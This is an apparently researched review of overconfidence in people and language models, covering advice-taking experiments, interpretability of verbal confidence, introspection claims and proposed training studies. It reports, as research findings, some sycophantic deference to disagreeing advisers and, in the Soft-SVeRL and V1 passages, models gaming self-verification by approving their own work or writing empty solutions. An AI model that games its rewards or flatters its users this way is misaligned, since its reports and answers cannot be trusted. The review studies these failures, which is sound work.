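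People also become attached to their choices. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) in which people first decided which way a field of moving dots was drifting and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates shifted toward the choice they had made. Henkel and Mather (2007) found that people's attachment to an option depends on having chosen it themselves, as Gemma's did. This is one of the closest matches between people and models, although nobody can measure an equivalent of the 21 points in people, because researchers can't hide a person's choice from them.

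The response to disagreement looks less human. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

With its own answer hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. An overreaction of that size would lower its confidence to 37%, enough to make it switch answers. Its reaction to agreement was nearly right, at 1.1 times the ideal strength.

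Gemma even followed worthless advice. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should have no effect. But when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Gemma's own answer was hidden, so it could see only the adviser's choice. When Gemma could see its own answer, disagreement still had about twice the ideal effect, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing that answer.

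People often show the opposite tendency, called *confirmation bias*. They look for evidence that supports their choice and give it extra weight. Kumaran and colleagues found no sign of this in Gemma's use of advice. They suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to criticism, and that testing models without such training could show whether it does. The APS column similarly suggests that models may give answers they have reason to doubt because training has made them "people pleasers".

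People can also rely too much on advice. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Among people who had been less confident at first, accuracy rose by 8.6 points, but overconfidence rose by 7 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 14 points. Those who had been more confident hardly changed. So people, like Gemma, are easier to influence when they are unsure. Sun and colleagues didn't measure the more important difference, which is whether people react more strongly to disagreement than to agreement.

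GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B also stuck to their answers when they could see them, and overreacted to disagreement. The reasoning model o1-preview stuck to answers it could see too, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't compare its confidence with the ideal because they didn't have access to its token probabilities.

### A test of overprecision

In all these studies, it is hard to separate overestimation of one's score from overprecision, which is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a planned study that would measure overprecision directly. It would ask people and models to estimate how likely different outcomes are, then compare the spread of their beliefs with the true spread of outcomes.

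The measure of spread is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the middle. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 16, 18, 20, 22 or 24 degrees. The average distance from 20 is 2.4 degrees. A forecast that gives 20 degrees a 50% chance, and 18 and 22 degrees 25% each, has the right average but a spread of only 1 degree, so the person making it is too certain about tomorrow's temperature.

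Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people are overconfident because they don't spread their probabilities widely enough to allow for what they don't know. People know they lack information, but they don't know how to account for that in their estimates. If models have the same problem, their probability distributions should also be too narrow, especially on topics they know little about. The choice of topics will matter, because a model that had learned the typical spread of temperatures could do well on questions about them without being good at judging its own ignorance.

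Moore registered the study on a website where researchers predict the results of experiments, and predictions closed in June 2026. He doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

Newer models also need testing. The studies that directly compared models with people used models from early 2025 or before, and there seem to be no calibration tests of models released in late 2026. Cash and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the year and a half in which they collected data, but reasoning models did much better in LifeEval. Neither result reliably predicts how current models would respond.

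### When the same response has different causes

A model can respond as people do because it has learned how people talk. Human writing contains many examples of people defending what they have just said and of people apologizing after being corrected. A model trained to continue such text could keep its answer in one situation and give it up in another without judging how likely the answer is to be right. Measuring token probabilities instead of stated confidence doesn't rule this out, because models learn those probabilities from human text too.

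In Fortune (2026), a researcher described a study in which chatbots and people often assigned different percentages to words such as "probably" and "likely". A model can therefore copy a familiar phrase but use it for a different probability than a person would.

Differences between people and models can also mislead. If post-training teaches a model to report high confidence, that training could hide a similarity in how people and models judge their answers. The table therefore lists the explanation each result favors, though no result proves its explanation.

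| Change | Effect in people | Effect in models | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Overconfidence usually grows | Overconfidence usually grows, by very different amounts | None clearly; statistical effects could contribute in both |
| Doing the task before estimating the score | Estimates fell in all three tasks and became more accurate in two | Estimates rose in ChatGPT and Gemini but fell in Claude Haiku | Different mechanisms, weakly |
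| Estimating without answering | No matching experiment | Much less overconfidence on hard questions, some underconfidence on easy ones | None until researchers run the same test on people |
| Considering alternatives or missing information | Reduced overconfidence in some experiments | Reduced calibration error in two of three models | Shared mechanism, weakly |
| Longer reasoning | No matching experiment | Helped in some studies and did harm in another | None |
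| Feedback | Helped when people could use it to recognize their mistakes | Gemini stayed far too optimistic after practice with answers | Different mechanisms, very weakly |
| Playing an expert or a layperson | No matching experiment | Confidence changed but accuracy stayed about the same | Different mechanisms, if models are copying how such people talk |
| Seeing one's own earlier answer | People favor what they have already chosen | Gemma became overconfident by 21 points | Shared mechanism, unless models learned the habit from text |
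| Disagreement from an adviser | People often give more weight to supporting evidence | Gemma reacted about 2.6 times too strongly | Different mechanisms |

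## How models compute confidence, and how that compares with people

People and models can react alike for different reasons, so a comparison also has to cover how each arrives at its confidence. Psychologists and neuroscientists have two main accounts of how people do it, and researchers have begun to look for both mechanisms inside language models.

### Reading out a choice or checking it

Suppose you watch a cloud of moving dots and decide whether it is drifting left or right. According to the *first-order* account, your brain sums the evidence into one signal. You choose the direction the signal favors, and your confidence is how strongly the signal favors it. According to the *second-order* account, you use one signal to choose, then evaluate that choice using another signal that only partly overlaps with the first.

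Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out what each account predicts. Say the signal *x* averages +1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left, with a standard deviation of 1, and both directions are equally common. The probability that the dots are drifting right is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*x*))

If *x* is 0.2, you choose right with 60% confidence, and if *x* is −1, you choose left with 88% confidence. Your confidence can't fall below 50%, because any signal that made the other direction more likely would have changed your choice. Someone who computed confidence this way could feel unsure but could never believe they had just made a mistake.

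Yet people often notice their mistakes without any feedback (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012, *Metacognition in human decision-making*). To do so, they need information that didn't go into the choice, perhaps because it arrived late. If *x* was 0.2 when you chose "right" and a second signal of −1 arrives a moment later, the total is −0.8 and your confidence in "right" drops to 17%. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional account. Because it can also explain error detection, noticing a mistake doesn't prove that someone has a separate checking signal.

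Your own choice counts as evidence only in the second-order account. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging somebody else's answer. If a friend who is correct 84% of the time says the dots moved right, and you saw nothing useful yourself, you should be 84% confident in her answer. You can treat your own choice the same way, though it is weaker evidence when the signal behind it overlaps with the signal you use to check it. In one of their simulations, confidence was about 70% even when the checking signal favored neither direction.

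This suggests that someone who is right only 60% of the time but believes they are right 84% of the time will trust their own choices too much. Fleming and Daw found that slightly wrong beliefs about how noisy the two signals are could produce either overconfidence or underconfidence. Language models may do something similar when they become more confident in an answer because it appears to be their own.

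Some experiments support the second-order account, which predicts that confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones better when people give it after choosing, because they can then take the choice into account. Siedlecka and colleagues found this in an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw discuss. In both experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people's metacognitive efficiency rose when they had information about their own action. *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* found that people were less confident when the evidence was unreliable than when it was weak, although both conditions were equally difficult. This difference would be hard to explain if confidence were a direct readout of the evidence behind the choice. Still, these are mostly quick judgments about simple stimuli, and Fleming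 and Daw don't argue that people always evaluate their choices this way.

### A noisy estimate of one's own reliability

Confidence could also start from the signal behind the choice but adjust it for how trustworthy that signal is. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2023), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, proposed that people calculate

confidence signal = distance of the evidence from the dividing line ÷ estimated noise in the evidence

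and say they are confident when the result passes some threshold. The estimate of the noise is right on average but varies from one decision to the next. Boundy-Singer and colleagues call this variation *meta-uncertainty*, or uncertainty about one's own uncertainty.

Suppose the true noise is 1 and the threshold for confidence is 1.75. On a hard question, the evidence is 1 unit from the line. Dividing that distance by the noise gives 1, so the person should say "not confident". If they estimate the noise at 0.5, they get 2 and say "confident". On an easy question, the evidence is 2.5 units from the line, so they should say "confident". If they estimate the noise at 1.5, they get about 1.7 and say "not confident". Meta-uncertainty therefore produces too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones, though the two effects differ in size. In the researchers' simulations, "confident"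 reports on the hardest questions rose sharply when meta-uncertainty was high, while the choices stayed just as accurate.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested the parts of the model on data from 19 people who had sorted tilted patterns into two categories. For all 19, the model fitted better when it divided distance by the noise than when it used distance alone, and it fitted better still when the estimate of the noise could vary. In data from six earlier studies, the amount of this variation, called meta-uncertainty, differed between people but was stable over time for each person.

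The model also has a threshold for when a person says "confident". Lowering it raises confidence on every question without changing how well the person evaluates the evidence.

### A signal that forms just after the answer

When someone asks a language model how confident it is in an answer, the model could work out its confidence then, or it could retrieve an evaluation it had already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

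A model processes text in a series of layers (62 in Gemma) and builds up a long list of numbers, its internal activity, at each token. This activity can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given in an earlier run, then a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had no access to the request at the line break, so any confidence signal there must have formed before anyone asked for a rating.

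They looked for one by changing the activity at single tokens.

*Steering* tests whether changing the activity at a token can raise or lower confidence. The researchers averaged Gemma's activity over 25 questions on which it was most confident, and subtracted the average for 25 on which it was least confident. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference reflected confidence, not accuracy. Adding this difference at the line break raised the confidence Gemma stated on other questions, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma gave its rating, with the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break.

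*Patching* tests whether a single token carries enough information to restore confidence. The researchers first replaced the answer with an uninformative average, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activity at one token in one layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the neighboring token recovered none. In a related test, they left the answer unchanged and averaged out the activity at the line break, which partly disrupted Gemma's ratings.

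*Swapping* tests whether the activity carries confidence or just the content of the answer. The researchers took the activity at the line break from a question Gemma was unsure about and inserted it into one Gemma was confident about. Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects, so the disruption of inserting activity from another question couldn't explain the result.

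Finally, the researchers blocked information from passing between particular tokens. Blocking it from the question and answer to the last token changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant path did. With a shorter prompt, blocking it from the line break to the last token changed about 21%. Blocking it from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

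This is strong evidence against the idea that Gemma evaluates its answer only when asked. But the prompt began by announcing a question and an answer the model had given earlier, which may have encouraged Gemma to evaluate the answer. The effects were also partial, and Kumaran and colleagues think there may be other routes.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model. Averaging out the line break in Magistral had no effect, apparently because its written reasoning also contained information about confidence. The experiments covered only three models, and most used short answers with no written reasoning. Gemma was also fairly well calibrated on these questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12. The experiments therefore show how confidence forms, but not why it is often too high.

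### Does the signal contain more than token probability?

In a model, a first-order account would say that stated confidence is just a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarized each answer's token probabilities in six ways, such as the average and the lowest. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Activity at the line break explained a further 38%. (They measured this at layer 40, later than the layers in which steering and swapping worked best, so some of that information may play no part in the rating.)

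Kumaran and colleagues also tried steering, patching and averaging at the token just before the answer, where Gemma selects the answer's first word, but none of these changed its confidence. They conclude that Gemma evaluates an answer separately from producing it, as the second-order account says people do.

But a separate evaluation isn't necessarily better. Gemma's average token probability distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 compared with 0.71). The extra information in stated confidence could include both real clues about the answer and irrelevant ones, such as how familiar the topic is.

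To show that the extra information is useful, researchers would have to find that it helps models catch mistakes that token probabilities miss. Kumaran and colleagues cite their own later work, which links error detection to the same position after the answer.

### The components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for what inflates models' confidence. They had two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

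Before a model writes a number, it gives each possible next token a score. The researchers took the average score for a set of high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for a set of low ratings, from 0 to 30. A larger difference means the model leans more toward high confidence. They then replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, without changing the rest of the prompt, and measured how the difference changed.

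The true answer sometimes raised the model's confidence and sometimes lowered it. Zhao and colleagues studied the cases where it sharply lowered confidence, meaning the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one. They traced which of the model's internal connections accounted for the drop. The most important ones ran through a small number of components in the middle and later layers. These were mostly MLP blocks, which transform the information at each token, along with a few attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

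Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' bias toward high ratings on the two sets of questions where the researchers tried this. The components were also largely the same across question sets. For Qwen, eight of the top ten on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, were also in the top ten on both other sets.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the models' confidence by steering the top ten components away from high ratings. They tested this on all the questions, including those they had not used to find the components.

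| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE with the best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| | NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| | NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

These improvements are weaker evidence about the mechanism than their size suggests, because the models were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their ratings would have reduced the error. Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to convert stated confidence into accuracy, did better than steering in all four comparisons the researchers report, and it doesn't change the model's internals. The researchers present steering as a complement to such methods and as a further test of the components.

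Improving calibration can also worsen discrimination between right and wrong answers. When the researchers increased the steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, its ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score, which also penalizes poor discrimination, worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering made Llama's overall level of confidence more accurate by making its individual ratings less informative.

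A control experiment for the swap ruled out the possibility that the components respond to whether an answer is true. Qwen was confident in whatever answer it had given, true or not. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the true answer ("politician"), another way of saying it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Averaged over many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the lean toward high ratings by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 points.

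All the replacements appeared in the assistant's message, where the model's own answer had been. The assistant label therefore can't be the only reason models trust their own answers. It also seems to matter whether the answer is one the model would have given. However, Zhao and colleagues had picked cases in which replacing the answer made a big difference. When they analyzed the opposite cases, in which the true answer raised confidence, they found a different group of components, which included none of the original top ten. Their results describe one way a model can become highly confident, but they don't cover everything that determines its rating.

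The components that inflated confidence were also mostly different from the ones that retrieved the answer. In Qwen, the two groups shared only three of their top ten components. This fits the idea that the model evaluates its answer separately, though the evaluation did little to check whether the answer was right. Fleming and Daw's second-order account can explain error detection because the checking signal adds independent information about what is true. A second stage that mostly responds to which answer the model gave would not have this advantage in detecting errors.

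### Information that doesn't reach the rating

Models may also have better information about their accuracy than their ratings show. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) trained probes on the internal activity of five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to predict whether an answer was right. Kale compared the probes' predictions with the confidence the models stated after answering.

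| Questions | Change in ECE with a probe | Change in AUROC with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Math | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.18 | +0.15 |

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on examples marked right or wrong, and the models' ratings weren't. The probes could reduce ECE just by learning how often the model is right overall. The improvement in AUROC is more informative because it means the probes were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

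The probes were usually most accurate in the middle layers, around 16 to 24, and often got worse toward the final layers. Together with Zhao and colleagues' results, this suggests that some information about accuracy is lost or overridden before the model produces its rating. But nobody has shown this by tracing both the information and the rating in the same model, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

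Kale also asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. Stated confidence was generally somewhat better afterward, with the biggest improvement in math, where the AUROC of two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 0.61 to 0.77. This resembles the human finding that people judge a choice better once they have made it. A simpler explanation is that working through a math problem reveals how hard it is. The result contrasts with Xu and colleagues' finding that models were often better calibrated when they didn't answer, although their models estimated scores for sets of ten questions.

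### Is this introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the evidence doesn't support the claim that a model with a confidence signal is examining its own thinking. (This is a different team from the Singh and colleagues who tested models on programming languages.) The paper sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report has to depend on something about its internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. The report also has to come from a representation *of* that state, rather than from something that merely varies with it.

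The second condition is stricter than Fleming and Daw's version of "second-order", which requires only that confidence draw on a partly separate signal. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal activity gets unusually strong. The rule could be very accurate without representing the model's thinking, just as a metal strip can bend in the heat without representing the temperature.

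Singh and colleagues reexamined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, models learned to predict labels that the experimenters had calculated from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the most common label.

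In the second kind, researchers steered a model's activity toward a concept such as "poetry" and asked whether it had noticed an injected thought. Singh and colleagues also tested models without steering them, instead writing in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported an injected thought here too. Even when they could name the prompt as the cause, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection, so they may only have detected that something was odd.

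Neither experiment involved stated confidence, so the results don't contradict Kumaran and colleagues'. But the same doubt applies to the signal at the line break, which might represent "my answer is probably right" or something simpler that usually goes with right answers, such as a familiar name. Swapping shows that the signal affects the rating, but not which of the two it represents.

Human confidence might not always pass such a strict test either. Singh and colleagues cite research in which people made up explanations for their own behavior, and work by Koriat showing that people can seem to have insight into their memory when they are relying on cues such as familiarity. If people and models both judge answers by how familiar the topic is, they could become overconfident through the same mechanism, even if neither introspects in the strong sense.

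None of this shows that models are conscious. Self-evaluation interests consciousness researchers partly because of conditions such as blindsight. Fleming and Daw describe how some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can tell visual stimuli apart far better than chance but have little idea which of their answers were right. Some studies of AI therefore test for self-monitoring as one possible indicator of consciousness. But accurate self-monitoring doesn't require experience, as the rule that prints a message about activations illustrates. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers who ran one of the most carefully controlled demonstrations of self-report in models said they weren't claiming conscious awareness. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process they found counts as introspection in a stronger sense, let alone consciousness.

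### How close is the resemblance to people?

Kumaran and colleagues' results fit the second-order account of human confidence better than the simplest first-order one. Gemma's confidence depends on activity that forms after the answer and draws on the answer's words. Similarly, in Fleming and Daw's model, people use their own choice as evidence about how well they did.

But Fleming and Daw describe what a system has to work out, and deliberately say little about the steps it takes. A person and a language model could both evaluate their answers separately from producing them, yet do it in completely different ways. Their account also applies equally to well-calibrated and overconfident people. The resemblance makes it more plausible that people and models form confidence through the same mechanism, but it doesn't explain why either becomes overconfident.

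Zhao and colleagues' inflating components have no established counterpart in people. The closest candidate is people's tendency to favor an option after choosing it, which Kumaran and colleagues mention as one way a second-order evaluation can be biased. Qwen's greater confidence in its own answers looks similar. Another candidate is the threshold in Boundy-Singer and colleagues' model. A low threshold can raise a person's stated confidence without affecting how they evaluate the evidence. However, researchers inferred the threshold from people's ratings rather than finding it in the brain, and it can be too low for many reasons, including a wish to impress others.

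Both studies of models' internals used post-trained models, and post-training can itself damage calibration. The studies therefore can't show whether the components that inflate confidence come from post-training, from imitating human text or from something else. If post-training created them, the level of overconfidence in models would have a different cause from the level in people, even if both evaluate their answers in similar ways.

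Finding these components doesn't refute the statistical explanation of the slope, because noise has physical causes too. If a person's estimate of their own reliability varies from moment to moment, something in the brain makes it vary, and a detailed enough brain scan might show where. That variation would still produce the hard–easy effect that the statistical explanation predicts. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly models leaned toward high ratings, but not whether that lean changed with difficulty, so the components they found may affect only the level of overconfidence.

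## Experiments that could separate the three explanations

To find the origin of the components that raise a model's confidence, researchers have to change the model's training and measure the effect on its overconfidence.

The table uses a testable version of each explanation: the dual-burden account for a shared mechanism, imitation and post-training rewards for different mechanisms, and noisy confidence around a default for the statistical explanation.

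| Change | Measure | Shared mechanism | Different mechanisms | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure skill on separate questions | Level | No change | No change | No change |
| | Slope | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Shrinks, and vanishes if luck was the only cause |
| | Discrimination | Worse in weak performers than their performance explains | No particular link with skill | Worse in weak performers, but only as much as their performance explains |
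| Train the skill | Level | Falls, partly because confidence in errors falls | Falls only because accuracy rises | Falls only because accuracy rises |
| | Slope | Flattens | No change | No change |
| | Discrimination | Rises more than performance explains | Little change | Rises in line with performance |
| Remove post-training | Level | Remains | Falls | No prediction |
| | Slope | Remains | May flatten | Remains |
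| | Discrimination | No change | May improve | No change |
| Remove human confidence language from the training text | Level | Remains | Falls, if models were copying it | No prediction |
| | Slope | Remains | May change | Remains |
| | Discrimination | No change | May improve | No change |

Using separate questions can't change the level of overconfidence, because average confidence and accuracy stay the same however researchers sort the answers. Training a skill lowers that level under all three explanations because it raises accuracy. Slope and discrimination are more informative in both cases.

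### Training skill and judgment separately

One way to test whether skill and self-assessment improve together, as *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* proposed, would be to take a single base model and teach it an invented programming language, which can't have appeared in its training text. The questions would ask what short programs print. Researchers would train four copies:

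- The *skill* copy learns from worked solutions.
- The *judging* copy sees answers and learns to label them right or wrong.
- The *both* copy gets both kinds of training.
- The *neither* copy gets the same amount of training on something unrelated.

The last copy needs unrelated training because almost any training can change how a model responds. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained a base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant helping users. None of the examples contained a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. Yet in chat format, the model switched from correct answers to suggested wrong ones at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

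No copy's training data includes confidence ratings. The judging copy trains on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it can't succeed by always saying "right". The skill copy learns from worked solutions instead of right-or-wrong rewards, because those rewards can inflate token probabilities.

Researchers then test every copy on two sets of new questions. They use one set to measure skill in each topic, such as loops or sorting, and the other to compare confidence with accuracy, so that a lucky guess can't affect both measurements. Besides measuring P(True), they should ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and let it choose between answering and passing, because P(True) alone would favor the judging copy, which has practiced almost the same task.

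Suppose the "neither" copy gets 40% of the questions right, and its confidence averages 80% when it is right and 76% when it is wrong. It is overconfident by about 38 points. If the "skill" copy gets 70% right with the same two averages, its overconfidence falls to about 9 points, even though it is no better at recognizing a mistake.

All four copies should also rate a fixed set of answers that the model gave before the training. The questions a trained copy still gets wrong are probably harder, so if each copy rated only its own answers, researchers would be comparing confidence in different mistakes. Every copy should also be told the same thing about whose answers they are, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers shown as their own.

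If the dual-burden account is right, the skill copy should become less confident in the old wrong answers, as Kruger and Dunning's students did after their lesson, even without practicing judgment. The judging copy should also get better at solving problems, since both tasks would use the same knowledge.

If imitation and rewards cause the overconfidence, each of the four copies should improve at what it practiced but keep giving high percentages. Training the copies on people's preferences afterward should raise their confidence further, whatever they had learned before.

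If the statistical explanation is right, the same line should relate confidence to accuracy in all four copies. Practice at judging should change confidence only if it changes accuracy, and ratings of the old answers should stay the same.

People can't be copied, so a matching human study would randomly assign them to the four kinds of training. They could learn an invented grammar, practice marking other people's sentences, do both, or do an unrelated task. Everyone would answer some questions and rate their answers before training, then rate the same answers again afterward. If skill training improved judgment in people but not in models, that would favor different mechanisms, while a shared mechanism would be more likely if people and models showed the same pattern across all four groups.

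A study with too few people could easily miss a real effect. If overconfidence varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. They need about 125 per group to detect that combining the two kinds of training changes overconfidence by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. For models, they need to repeat the training several times, because asking one copy thousands of questions can't show whether another training run would have turned out differently.

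### Learning to solve and learning to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to solve math problems, to judge their own solutions, or to do both in alternation. They gave no confidence ratings in training, but didn't measure confidence afterward. The table shows accuracy in percent.

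| Model | Solving, after solving training | Solving, after judging training | Solving, after both | Judging, before training | Judging, after solving training | Judging, after judging training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained to judge became about as good at solving as models trained to solve. But training to solve improved judgment only in the largest model. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't make models better at checking themselves, which would count against the dual-burden account.

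The evidence is weaker than that because the 7B model improved at judging almost as much from practice at solving problems as from practice at judging. The 1.5B model may have learned too little to show an effect. Training it to solve problems raised its score by at most 2 points on three benchmarks and lowered it on a fourth, when Chen and colleagues scored the most common of its repeated answers. A model that reasons its way to a verdict may also be practicing math, so the two kinds of training weren't fully separate.

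The judging scores in the table also come from solutions written by another model. And judging accuracy doesn't separate overconfidence from poor discrimination.

Training a model in both tasks can go wrong if it marks its own work. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that learned from its own verdicts came to approve nearly everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps. *V1* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model produces empty solutions because they are easy to judge correctly. With safeguards against this, learning to compare its own solutions made the model better at writing code. In the four-copy experiment, the copies' work should be marked against an answer key. Otherwise, the "both" copy could look overconfident because of a flaw in its training.

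### Teaching models to assess themselves

Self-assessment can improve without any gain in skill. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each question several times and measured how often they gave the same answer. They then trained the models to state the accuracy that usually went with that level of consistency.

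On new questions from the same subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy hardly changed. On grade-school math, for example, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The model already had useful information about its mistakes that it had not been expressing, which is hard to reconcile with a strict dual burden.

A further test separated discrimination from the level of confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state its raw consistency, without converting it to accuracy, discrimination was just as good but calibration error was 0.27 higher. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, so consistency by itself made it overconfident.

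Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found that models rely on consistency even when researchers train them on accuracy. They trained ten models to predict, before answering, their chance of being right. Across models and question sets, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the estimates the models stated before training.

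But on questions unlike the training data, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For one model answering medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.81. That model predicted high accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong.

Yax and colleagues note that Caziot and Mamassian (2021) found a similar pattern in people, whose confidence in what they see follows their consistency more closely than their accuracy. Basing confidence on consistency is therefore a promising candidate for a shared mechanism, and it would explain why a firm misconception produces more overconfidence than ignorance does. But these models had special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models base their confidence on consistency.

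The four-copy experiment should include unfamiliar topics too, because Yax and colleagues' models seem to have learned how well they do on particular topics near the training data. Steyvers and colleagues found that practice in rating single answers didn't help models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and practice in choosing didn't help them rate single answers. So if judging practice doesn't change a model's percentages, the model may still have learned to judge but failed to carry this over to a new format.

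A ceiling on confidence can hide an effect as well. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three reasoning models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They trained one of them with a reward of

correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This lowered the calibration error but didn't improve discrimination. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower.

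Rewards can reinforce only the confidence ratings a model produces. If it writes "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts, "30%" will rarely be reinforced, even when it would score better. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training models on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. Doing this in the four-copy experiment would break its rule against confidence ratings, but researchers could instead train probes on the copies' internal activity, as Kale did, to look for changes that the stated percentages don't show.

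### Tracing a bias through training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where models' biases come from by swapping their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination three times, because random differences between training runs also changed the results.

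They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they checked whether mentioning a number shifted a model's later estimate toward it. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same pretraining should have similar biases, even if they later learned from different instructions.

Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pretraining also mattered more than instruction data in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

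Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a lot. The pretrained models also differed in size and design, so "pretraining" here includes more than the training text. The experiment changed only the instruction data, not the preference training, which is the leading suspected cause of overconfidence. Itzhak and colleagues suggest applying the method to calibration next. Researchers could exchange preference data between models and measure confidence minus accuracy.

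Researchers could also measure confidence at each *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that predicts calibration after ordinary pretraining but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning. If rewards cause overconfidence, overconfidence should jump during reinforcement learning. Under the dual-burden account, discrimination in each subject should improve as the model learns that subject.

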